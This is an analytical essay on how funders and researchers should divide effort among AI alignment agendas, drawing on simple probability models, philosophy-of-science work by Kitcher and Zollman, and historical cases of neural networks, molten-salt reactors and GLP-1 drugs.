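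Oppenheimer also allowed for the possibility that dropping the gun was a mistake, since the measurements were new and might be wrong. He wound the work down in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month, with all essential staff and equipment and at most a month's delay.

The uranium plants were also in trouble that spring because neither of the two main methods enriched the material enough. In June Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion. The project had rejected this method at the start, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but that gave the other plants better material to start from. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, which cost less than 1% of the project's total. By the spring of 1945 the uranium was passing through all three processes in turn.

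Lenfle's main conclusion is that managers of parallel programs can move people between them, add new programs and combine rivals, as well as pick a winner. Combining rivals worked here because every process produced uranium at some level of enrichment, so one plant's output could feed the next.

This is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. The backup was also less decisive than it seems. By August 1944 Groves expected to have a uranium gun bomb within a year whether or not implosion worked. Implosion mainly made the $390 million plutonium works useful and supplied further bombs. Groves also had nearly unlimited money, whereas most funders can add to one program only by taking from another.

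### A budget of ten units

Suppose a funder has ten units of effort to divide between a favourite and one rival. With $x$ units the favourite succeeds with probability

$$0.5\,(1-e^{-x/4})$$

and with $x$ units the rival succeeds with probability

$$0.3\,(1-e^{-x/4})$$

Early units help most, and no amount of effort raises the favourite's chance above 0.5, because its central assumption may be false.

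If all ten units go to the favourite, the chance of success is 0.46. With seven units the favourite has a 0.41 chance, and with the other three the rival has a 0.16 chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.413)(1-0.158) = 0.51$$

so splitting is better. But if the rival can succeed only where the favourite does, it adds nothing, and the split gives 0.41. And if the funder has to spend three units on opening the rival before any research begins, only seven remain. The best division of those seven gives 0.43 even when the agendas are independent, so it is better to concentrate.

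Diminishing returns make the split attractive. The last three units spent on the favourite raise its chance of success by less than 5 percentage points. Spent on the rival, the same units give it a 16% chance of success, and in more than half of the cases where it succeeds, the favourite has failed. If the agendas are independent and starting work on the rival is free, the funder should give the first 3.4 units to the favourite and divide the rest equally between the two.

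A larger budget is therefore a reason to spread effort across agendas. With twenty units, the best split gives 0.61, compared with 0.50 for concentrating. This applies to alignment only if the new money buys more research. If a shortage of people who can lead a team keeps the real effort at ten units, doubling the money changes little. The formula also assumes that the first unit is the most productive. That is doubtful for a theoretical program that may need years before it has any results, so giving such a program a tiny share could be a waste.

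**Correlated failure** can remove the whole benefit of running several agendas. Funders usually don't know whether two agendas rest on the same assumption, but they can estimate the probability. In the example, the seven-three split beats concentrating only if the chance that the rival depends on the favourite's success is below about 50%. Giving the rival a single unit is still worthwhile up to about 68%, so as the probability rises, there is reason to shrink the rival's share before dropping it entirely.

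Setup cost matters most when the budget is small. With a budget of ten units, the rival program is worth opening only if setup costs less than about two. With twenty, it is worth opening even at a cost of three, because doing so raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.59. A funder who already runs both programs has paid the setup cost, so they should keep both, even if the rival would not be worth opening now.

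**A short deadline** can favour either one agenda or several, depending on how many people the funder has. If the ten units are ten years of work by one team and the deadline comes after three, the team should stay with the favourite, since three units are too few to divide. But if the funder has plenty of people and little time, it can't wait to see whether the favourite fails before starting the rival, so it has to run both at once, as Groves did.

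### Should alignment researchers spread out?

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that AI safety research should be varied because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like. Researchers who expect it to resemble current systems run experiments on those systems, and the others do more theory. Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also mentioned the idea of filtering grant applications for quality and then choosing among them by lottery, which would keep a panel's shared tastes from deciding everything.

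This is a good argument about correlated failure, but it doesn't account for how likely each agenda is to succeed. An agenda's assumptions can be unusual because hardly anyone believes them. In the ten-unit example, if the rival's highest possible chance of success were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the funder should give it nothing, however independent it was.

<br>

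## Will researchers spread out without being told to?

Most of the calculations so far are for one funder dividing a whole budget. In practice many people choose their own work, and each can choose sensibly while the field ends up badly divided. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with eighteenth-century chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. If one experiment in 1787 had moved the odds from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it, and every chemist always worked on the likelier theory, they would all have switched at once. With the evidence so close, chemistry would have done better with some people working on each theory.

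Kitcher thinks this can also hold when the evidence strongly favors one theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and the idea turned out to be right. Geology benefited from du Toit's choice, even though it may have been unreasonable for someone who only wanted to hold the likelier theory.

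### What the wish for credit does

Kitcher suggests that ambition can spread researchers across methods when pure curiosity doesn't. Suppose whoever solves a problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. A researcher's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crowding makes a method less attractive.

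Suppose there are ten researchers and the chances of success are the same as in the ten-unit budget, at most 0.5 for the favourite and 0.3 for the rival. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that either one succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

| On the favourite | On the rival | Prize chance for each person on the favourite | Prize chance for each person on the rival | Chance that anyone succeeds |
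|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.6% | – | 46% |
| 9 | 1 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 51% |
| 8 | 2 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 55% |
| 7 | 3 | 5.9% | 5.3% | 57% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 58% |

If everyone starts on the favourite, one person can raise their chance of the prize from 4.6% to 6.6% by leaving. A second person also gains by leaving. A third would see their chance fall from 5.4% to 5.3%, so the movement stops with eight people on the favourite and two elsewhere. The wish for credit has raised the chance of success from 46% to 55%, most of the way to the best possible 58%.

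In Kitcher's model, researchers lose nothing by changing agendas, but even a moderate loss can undo this result. If changing agendas cut a researcher's chance of the prize by a third, the first person to leave would have a 4.4% chance instead of 6.6%. That is worse than staying, so all ten would stay on the favourite.

Some agendas also need several people before they get anywhere. For these Kitcher uses a curve that starts slowly and speeds up. Suppose there are thirty researchers and each method needs ten to reach its full chance of success, $p$. With $n$ people, up to ten, the chance is

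$$p\left(3\left(\frac{n}{10}\right)^2 - 2\left(\frac{n}{10}\right)^3\right)$$

When all thirty researchers work on the favourite agenda, each has a 1.7% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched to the rival alone would have a 0.8% chance, so nobody switches. But if three switched together, each would have a 2.2% chance, and others would then follow until eleven were on the rival and the overall chance of success had risen from 50% to 80%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to the rival. A funder can do the same by hiring three people at once for a neglected agenda, whereas a single fellowship would probably fail.

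Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends this reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that the custom divides effort efficiently when making the same discovery again adds little for society. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that credit also depends on how news spreads through a community, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that the custom discourages people from repeating each other's experiments. That is a serious drawback in alignment, where a second team's confirmation that a safety method works may be worth nearly as much as the original result.

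Alignment also lacks the clear prize in Kitcher's model, a correct answer that everyone can recognize, so researchers earn credit from papers and benchmark scores instead. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, argues that most people in the field work on easy problems instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives. The post is a polemic, and its estimate of "most" is an impression. But if researchers earn credit for visible progress, ambition will draw them towards agendas that produce it quickly, even if those agendas are already crowded.

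### How shared results can end a good program

Even researchers who don't care about credit can abandon a good agenda together. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so using it doesn't help them learn whether the new one is better.

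Each trial has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so there is a 16% chance that both do. If the four researchers share those two misleading results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and all of them now prefer the old treatment. Nobody tries the new one again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

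Zollman then simulated larger groups, with random starting beliefs and 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers either formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, formed a ring with one member also linked to everybody, or all saw each other's results. The ring found the better method most often but took longest, while the group that shared everything was fastest and least reliable. Among all possible networks of six people, the chance of success ranged from about 80% to 90%, and networks with fewer links generally did better. Misleading results reached fewer people in those networks, so somebody was usually still testing the better method when more accurate results came in.

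Stubbornness has a similar effect. In a 2010 paper, Zollman gave the researchers more extreme starting beliefs, which kept some of them on a method after disappointing results. But he also warns, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining stubbornness with limited communication can make disagreement last so long that the group does worse than with either one alone.

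Like stubbornness, the difficulty of switching keeps researchers on an agenda through a run of bad results, which may preserve the agenda until better evidence arrives. But it also makes new agendas harder to start. If AI agents make switching easy, this accidental protection will weaken, and a single discouraging paper could lead everyone to leave an agenda within weeks. The loss would be small if agents could also restart the agenda easily, but it could be permanent if the agenda depends on a few experts.

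### Should alignment researchers talk less?

The alignment field is much like the group in which everyone sees everyone else's results. Researchers read the same forums, apply to the same few funders and often train in the same fellowships, so a striking result reaches most of them within days. If Zollman's finding applied directly, some isolation might help.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far the finding extends. In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. They kept his ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round but made the new method better. At 51%, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points, and from 52.5% upwards they could not detect one. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and a new method at 50.1%, the ring always succeeded and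 the fully connected group succeeded 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Isolation therefore helps only when few researchers, little data per round, or nearly equal success rates among methods make learning hard. Alignment may be one of those cases. An agenda can have a few dozen people on it, and their experiments provide little evidence about whether it would work on much more capable systems. The agendas may differ greatly in value, but the evidence so far barely distinguishes them.

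Even so, isolation would be a bad remedy for a field with a deadline, since it slows the spread of good results as much as bad ones. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it also withholds data where data is scarce. They prefer having some people continue to test the less promising option, or requiring more evidence before anyone drops it. In the medical example, all four researchers could have shared everything and still kept the question open if one of them had agreed in advance to run a third trial. That trial would have had a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment, and a favourable result would have brought the most optimistic researcher's estimate back up to 0.56.

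### Why individuals explore too little

Most researchers would rather have someone else run that extra trial. Suppose a researcher gives up 1 unit of value to try a neglected agenda, and the trial produces information worth 0.3 units to each of ten people in the field, including the researcher. The information is worth 3 units to the field as a whole, but the researcher has a net loss of 0.7.

*Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses simulations to challenge the idea that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. It found that encouraging unpopular, risky work can improve the results. The simulated researchers usually pick the option that has worked best so far and sometimes try the other. In Rosenstock and colleagues' runs of this model, groups of eight did better in a ring, where each member shares results with only two neighbors,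 than with full communication when each member tried the other option 5% of the time. At 35%, they did better with full communication. This effect also faded when the options were easier to tell apart. Still, it suggests that a field with enough exploration has little to gain from secrecy, so funders should pay for exploration and not restrict discussion on the field's forums.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) explain why employers mostly don't reward scientists for taking risks, though in principle they could. An employer can't easily see how risky a project was or how hard someone worked on it, so a risky project that failed looks much like one that failed for lack of effort. Employers therefore reward results, and scientists choose projects likely to produce them. Their model covers people who work alone or in small teams, as many alignment researchers do.

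### The argument about ambition

Dan Braun described the same problem in May 2026, when he wrote that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. He said that ambitious proposals often have no short-term milestones, which makes them hard for a grantmaker to evaluate. He also guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies what brain-like AI would mean for safety, could earn more than ten times as much at an AI company by doing less ambitious work.

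Buck Shlegeris agreed about jobs but mostly disagreed about funding, and thought that readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, were already too enthusiastic about new ambitious ideas. He was glad that people had tried the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. His main counterexample was mechanistic interpretability, whose apparent ambition, he said, had drawn people away from other work and made the research itself worse. He wished its researchers had become pragmatic earlier or been more careful in claiming progress.

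On funding, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the organization had made about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, by people trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends in a year. Two months later, Coefficient Giving announced its much larger grant to Resolution. These sums make it hard to argue that funders avoid ambitious work, though they don't show that it gets enough money. The complaint about jobs is better supported, since both men accept it.

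Nobody has measured what interpretability researchers would otherwise have done, so Shlegeris's claim about what the field has lost is a judgment. Braun, who works on interpretability, is no more neutral about it than Shlegeris. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, so he has more reason than most to defend it. Yet he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that it is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, although it still needs people.

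Those two opinions are compatible. In the table of ten researchers, the favourite deserves more people than the rival, but the ninth and tenth people on the favourite would do more good elsewhere. The exchange also equates ambitious agendas with neglected ones. Interpretability was ambitious and became fashionable, so a funder can't judge from ambition alone where another researcher would help most. The number of people already working on an agenda is a better guide.

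### What a funder adds

Suppose the ten-unit budget belongs to five funders with two units each, and the two agendas succeed or fail independently. The best split of any budget gives the first 3.4 units to the favourite, so a funder that looks only at its own two units will give them all to the favourite. If all five do this, the rival gets nothing and the chance of success is 46%, although the same money could have achieved 51% and every funder judged both agendas correctly.

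If one of the five learns that the others have put eight units into the favourite, it should put both of its own into the rival, which raises the chance of success from 46% to 50%. If the others have instead put four units into each agenda, it should back the favourite. So a funder doesn't have to spread its own money evenly, but it does need to know what the others are funding. Even a funder with a strong opinion may be right to spend everything on the agenda it thinks is second best.

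Because public records are so incomplete, funders would have to ask each other and the companies how many people work on each agenda and what assumption the work rests on. Otherwise each may assume someone else is covering the rival agenda. If the rival agenda is expensive to start, they should also agree on who will start it, so that they don't pay for the same setup twice.

Having several funders helps less if they all take the same advice. One commenter on Braun's post estimated that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and that many of them have strong opinions and favourite directions. Five funders who consult the same three reviewers will tend to reject the same agendas. They could reduce this risk by exchanging lists of what they fund while choosing different reviewers. This may be feasible, since Braun says leading interpretability researchers could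 assess far more proposals than they are asked to.

A funder that leaves an agenda to others also depends on them to keep supporting it. A company can reassign its team in one planning cycle, and a fall in AI share prices could force several donors to stop at once. Funders who rely on each other's programs should agree to give several months' notice before closing one, so that another funder could take over the salaries before the money ran out.

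## Which research programs were dropped and later revived, and why?

If every funder leaves a program at about the same time, nobody is left to take over its staff, and the program may disappear for decades. This happened to neural networks and molten-salt reactors. GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, were revived sooner because another company took them up soon after the first dropped them. All three programs came back, so they can't show how often a dropped program deserves revival, but they help explain what makes revival possible.

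### Neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units that pass signals to one another, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the Mark 1 perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). It had 400 input units, 512 intermediate units and 8 outputs, and it could adjust only the last layer of connections. The main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for a computer to follow.

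In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book that many people remember as the end of this early work. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), they proved that perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections have severe limits, but they themselves called their view that extra layers wouldn't help much an intuitive judgement.

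A unit with two inputs is enough to illustrate the limits. Each input, $x_1$ or $x_2$, is either 0 or 1, and the unit switches on if

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the strengths of the connections and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose the unit should switch on only when exactly one input is 1. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be above $\theta$. But then their sum is also above $\theta$, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1, however it is trained.

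Minsky and Papert proved similar results for whole perceptrons. A perceptron can tell whether the number of black squares in a picture is odd or even only if at least one intermediate unit receives input from the entire picture. To tell whether a shape is in one piece on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, it needs some units that receive input from many hundreds of points. That defeats the purpose of a perceptron, which was to combine many small, local observations. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

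These proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to networks with more layers. In the two-input example, the problem can be solved by adding one unit that switches on only when both inputs are 1 and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. Researchers had known since at least 1961 that such hidden units could help, but they lacked a good way to train them. When a network gave a wrong answer, nobody could work out which of the earlier connections to change. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970 that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored.

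*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that most readers drew a stronger conclusion from the proofs, that neural networks as a whole had no future. In Olazaran's view, this reading prevailed because symbolic AI had become an established field with its own funding and institutions, and the reading helped justify that field's position.

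Much of the field had left before the book came out, which supports the idea that the proofs alone did not end the program. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved into robotics after its neural network funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved into signal processing. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before 1969. ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could offer millions and preferred symbolic AI. But Minsky and Papert's arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s, so they may have driven people away before the book was published.

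Widrow thought the book was irrelevant to the more sophisticated machines his group had built. He still didn't go back to neural networks, which is an example of hysteresis. Returning no longer seemed practical, because his group already had successful work elsewhere and would have had to give it up.

Rosenblatt worked on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971. A few researchers carried on after that, including Geoffrey Hinton and Teuvo Kohonen in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Many of them moved closer to neuroscience or psychology. They could continue because neighbouring fields had their own reasons to employ people who studied networks of neurons, not because any funder was deliberately keeping them in reserve.

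Fewer people joined the field and, perhaps more importantly, fewer paid attention to it. In the 1970s Paul Werbos developed a method for training several layers, but met considerable resistance to using it on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a similar method, backpropagation, and this time people listened. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and then changes each connection slightly to reduce the error. The units have to respond gradually, because if they switched abruptly on or off, a slight change in a connection would usually make no difference to the output.

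The Office of Naval Research (ONR) and a private foundation supported Rumelhart's group when, as an ONR official later recalled, nobody was sure the work would amount to anything. The group also had more allies than Werbos. Some of its members had worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, and others had become frustrated with symbolic methods.

Participants in the controversy have described it differently at different times. In 1981 Minsky said that the book had stopped research on perceptrons. By 1988, after the revival, Papert complained that AI researchers had misused it as proof that neural networks were universally bad, and pointed out that more than half of it was about things perceptrons could do. Olazaran notes that both men by then had an interest in playing down their part in the rejection.

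The revival of the 1980s faded too. Progress seemed slow, and according to BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*, the technology industry turned to other methods. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that funds long-term research. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a program on neural networks and perception, which Hinton led for ten years and which cost about $10 million. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton. Sandusky (2024) reports in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that the program's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, and that more than 2,700 people have attended since.

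In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from their network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018) reports that Hinton had by then spent more than 30 years on an idea that most other scientists dismissed. Within a few years neural networks had become the standard approach to AI.

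### Was the early judgement right until computers improved?

An idea can win because it suits the machines of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives neural networks as perhaps the clearest case of an idea that lost because it didn't suit them. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are slow at this because they work through instructions one at a time and fetch data through a single channel to memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, can do many simple multiplications at once.

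Researchers began using GPUs for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats, with one a year later that used two cores and four GPUs for the same task. Software had also been a problem, because LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages in AI until the mid-1990s, were good for writing logical rules but awkward for building networks.

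On this view, ONR was sensible to refuse Rosenblatt a bigger machine. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt there, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because engineers had no practical way to build what it needed. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy*, the difficulty was that a neural network in hardware needs many parts working at the same time, whereas early computers were affordable because they reused one small piece of silicon for every calculation.

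Hardware explains only part of the delay. Between 1969 and 1986, the main obstacle was the lack of an accepted way to train hidden units, and Werbos found a way to train them using 1970s computers. By Hooker's count, researchers invented backpropagation three separate times, starting in 1963. This suggests that the idea wasn't especially hard to find, but few people were in a position to see what it was good for.

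After 1986, computing power was a much bigger obstacle. By 1989, LeCun and colleagues had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks, the type that won in 2012. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip in 2012 had about 8,000 times as many as one in 1986. The winning network also needed over a million labelled photographs, which would have been very hard to collect before the internet.

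The funders of 1969 were therefore probably right not to pay for a giant perceptron, but they were wrong if they thought the theory could not be developed further. Funding a few researchers to work on training several layers would have cost little and might have led to backpropagation ten years sooner. Even that might not have brought the 2012 result forward by much, since the photographs and the GPUs would still have become available when they did. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware.

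Alignment funders face a similar question when an agenda depends on tools that its researchers don't control. Debate needs models that can argue well and find flaws in each other's arguments. If debates between weak models fail to help human judges, that is only slight evidence against debate between stronger ones. A proof that dishonest debaters can always win would be much more serious, because better models wouldn't remove the problem. Before closing a program, a funder can ask whether its evidence is a proof of this kind or a failure that better tools might fix. *Perceptrons* contained both a proof and a guess, and the guess was responsible for most of the harm to neural network research.

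Hooker also warns that today's chips may be putting new ideas at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimized for standard neural networks. Designing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. An alignment agenda that requires a different kind of AI system would have to overcome this lack of suitable hardware as well as prove its ideas, while an agenda that studies existing models can use the chips already available.

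### Molten-salt reactors

Most nuclear reactors use solid fuel and carry the heat away with water. In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is part of a hot liquid salt, so operators can add fuel and remove waste without shutting down. The design can also turn thorium, a fairly common metal, into uranium-233, which can be used as fuel.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small experimental molten salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, and it worked well. In 1968 it became the first reactor to run on uranium-233, although other reactors had made that fuel from thorium and the Oak Ridge reactor contained no thorium.

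The US Atomic Energy Commission already favoured the sodium-cooled fast breeder over the molten-salt reactor for making new fuel. It ended most of the molten-salt work in the early 1970s, and after a brief restart the program closed for good in 1976. There were technical reasons to doubt the molten-salt design, because products of the nuclear reaction cracked the metal that held the salt and radioactive tritium could escape through hot metal. But Oak Ridge's engineers were working on both problems, and the sodium breeder had serious problems of its own. When Congress stopped funding Clinch River, the plant meant to demonstrate the breeder, in 1983, the United States no longer had a molten-salt team to fall back on.

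A good experimental result did not protect the program, because the commission had mostly made its choice before the result came in. Afterwards, small groups in France, Japan and elsewhere published design studies, but about 54 years passed before anyone ran another molten-salt reactor.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences revived molten-salt research in January 2011 with a program budgeted at 3 billion yuan ($444 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up*. One of the program's aims was to own all the intellectual property in the technology. The program began because a government with plenty of money and different priorities decided the old design was worth having, not because of a breakthrough in the research.

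Construction of a 2-megawatt experimental reactor in the Gobi Desert started in September 2018. It was reportedly completed in August 2021, three years ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*. The reactor received an operating licence in June 2023. It first sustained a nuclear reaction that October and reached full power in June 2024, according to AVEVA's *China's TMSR-LF1 fuses two nuclear breakthroughs in one reactor*.

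In November 2025 the institute that runs the reactor announced that it had turned thorium into uranium-233. China Daily's *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* explains that the evidence came from measurements of protactinium-233, which forms during the conversion. Doing this inside a molten-salt reactor is new. China Daily describes the reactor as the first anywhere to do it, but other types of reactor had done so decades earlier, including those that supplied Oak Ridge.

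The reactor is also a long way from running mainly on thorium. It holds around 50 kilograms of thorium, and its fuel is uranium enriched to just under 20%, according to oEnergetice.cz's *Liquid-fuel reactor produces uranium-233 from thorium for first time*. The experiment supports the basic idea but doesn't settle whether such reactors can make electricity cheaply.

Oak Ridge left detailed reports on its salts, metals and operating experience, many of which are now public online. The reports gave a great advantage to the Chinese engineers, who knew from the start that such a reactor could run for years, which materials had worked, and where the cracks had appeared.

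Even so, the new program took almost thirteen years to get its reactor running. Oak Ridge started designing its reactor, which was about four times as powerful, in 1960 and had it running in 1965. The comparison is partly unfair to China, because Oak Ridge already had staff who had run a smaller molten-salt reactor in 1954 as part of a project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Modern licensing also takes longer, and almost two years passed between the Chinese reactor's reported completion and its operating licence.

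China was also trying to build an industry, which took more than reports. A report can give the recipe for an alloy, but manufacturers still have to learn to make it in quantity, and welders have to learn to join it. *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* (Wu and Li, 2025) reports that more than 90% of the reactor's components, including all the key ones, came from Chinese manufacturers. Much of the $444 million therefore bought abilities that Oak Ridge and its suppliers had in 1969 but lost when the orders stopped. As with the atomic bomb designs that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied, the documents helped later engineers avoid many mistakes but did not give them the experience of the people who wrote them.

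### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It makes the pancreas produce more insulin when blood sugar is high, and it reduces appetite. Svetlana Mojsov and Joel Habener identified its active form in 1986 (Friedman, 2024, *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs*).

In the late 1980s, a Pfizer-funded startup was already trying to turn the hormone GLP-1 into a diabetes drug. Its trials in people found that GLP-1 lowered blood sugar and slowed stomach emptying. Pfizer ended the project in 1990 or 1991 anyway, and the startup folded. Bylund's *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades* quotes a first-hand account published in 2024 by Jeffrey Flier, a Harvard researcher on the startup's team. Flier recalls hearing that Pfizer's leaders had concluded there would never be another injectable diabetes treatment besides insulin. They didn't explain why. By one account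 from inside the project, Pfizer gave the team a year to find a way to deliver the hormone without a needle, and the team failed.

This account comes from the side that lost its project, and Pfizer may have had other reasons. The company's reluctance did have a serious basis, because half of any dose of natural GLP-1 disappears from the blood within one or two minutes, so a patient would have needed a constant drip. If Flier is right, Pfizer's mistake was to treat patients' dislike of needles as a permanent obstacle. Chemists could make the hormone last longer, and patients would be much more willing to inject a drug once a day or once a week.

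Researchers did work on the idea during the decades when Bylund's title suggests nobody did. The Boston hospital that ran the trials had kept the rights, and Bylund himself reports that the Danish company Novo Nordisk acquired them in 1992. Academic groups reported in 1992 and 1993 that GLP-1 helped patients with diabetes, so the evidence didn't depend on Pfizer's files. Novo Nordisk specialized in insulin and had no objection to injected drugs. It had a team working on new approaches by the early 1990s, and the chemist Lotte Knudsen was leading that team by 1995.

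Knudsen's team wanted a drug with a half-life of about ten hours, so that one injection a day would be enough. They attached a fatty acid to the hormone, which makes it bind to albumin, a protein in the blood. *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide*, the company scientists' own account, explains that this protects the hormone from the enzyme that breaks it down and keeps the kidneys from filtering it out. The resulting drug, liraglutide, had a half-life of 13 hours.

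Liraglutide nearly failed in trials. Some patients felt sick, and lower doses didn't work well enough. The team eventually found that patients could tolerate an effective dose if they started low and increased it gradually. The drug won approval for diabetes in 2010. Knudsen then pushed for trials in obesity, despite resistance inside Novo Nordisk. A later drug, semaglutide, has a half-life of a week. In obesity trials, patients on semaglutide lost 12.4 percentage points more of their body weight than those on a placebo. Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic and Wegovy.

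Other companies took approaches that Novo Nordisk had considered and put aside. John Eng found a molecule similar to GLP-1 in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, and it lasted for hours without modification. Amylin Pharmaceuticals turned it into exenatide, which won US approval in April 2005, according to *For Weight Loss*. Merck developed a pill that blocks the enzyme that destroys GLP-1. It was approved for diabetes in 2006 but has little or no effect on weight. Because different companies were developing three approaches, the setbacks with liraglutide delayed one drug but did not stop the field.

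Doctors prescribed exenatide even though it required two injections a day. Disproving the belief that Flier attributes to Pfizer's leaders took about 14 years, but the field was idle for at most a year or two of that time. Researchers spent most of the rest finding longer-lasting molecules, choosing doses and running trials, which Pfizer would also have had to do. Pfizer's exit may have delayed the first drug by a few years, which matters for such a common disease, but 30 years is far too high an estimate.

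Pfizer itself paid more. It returned to the field with pills, and Muller's *Pfizer rocked by failure of weight-loss pill* (2023) reports that it dropped one version of danuglipron in December 2023 because of side effects. It gave up on the drug altogether in April 2025 because of liver injury, according to epocrates' *Pfizer halts development of oral GLP-1 drug due to liver injury* (2025). That November it bought Metsera, a young company developing long-lasting injections, the type of drug Pfizer's leaders had once ruled out, for up to about $10 billion. Not all of that was the cost of restarting, because Pfizer was also paying for a share of a market that hardly existed in 1991.

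Eli Lilly recovered more easily from a similar mistake. It had walked away from a patent on GLP-1 for obesity because people there thought obesity was harmless, according to ConscienHealth (2025). But Lilly kept working on diabetes and still had people who understood the hormone, whereas the team Pfizer had paid for was gone. In 2002 Lilly became Amylin's partner on exenatide. It later developed tirzepatide, which combines the effects of GLP-1 and another gut hormone and led to an average weight loss of 21% in people with obesity.

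### New evidence or new circumstances?

| | Neural networks | Molten-salt reactors | GLP-1 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for stopping | No accepted way to train several layers, and funders preferred symbolic AI | The funder preferred another reactor | Pfizer reportedly saw no future for a new injection |
| Who carried on | Scattered academics | A few groups doing design studies | University laboratories and Novo Nordisk |
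| Length of the gap | 17 years to backpropagation, 43 to the ImageNet result | About 54 years between running reactors | A year or two |
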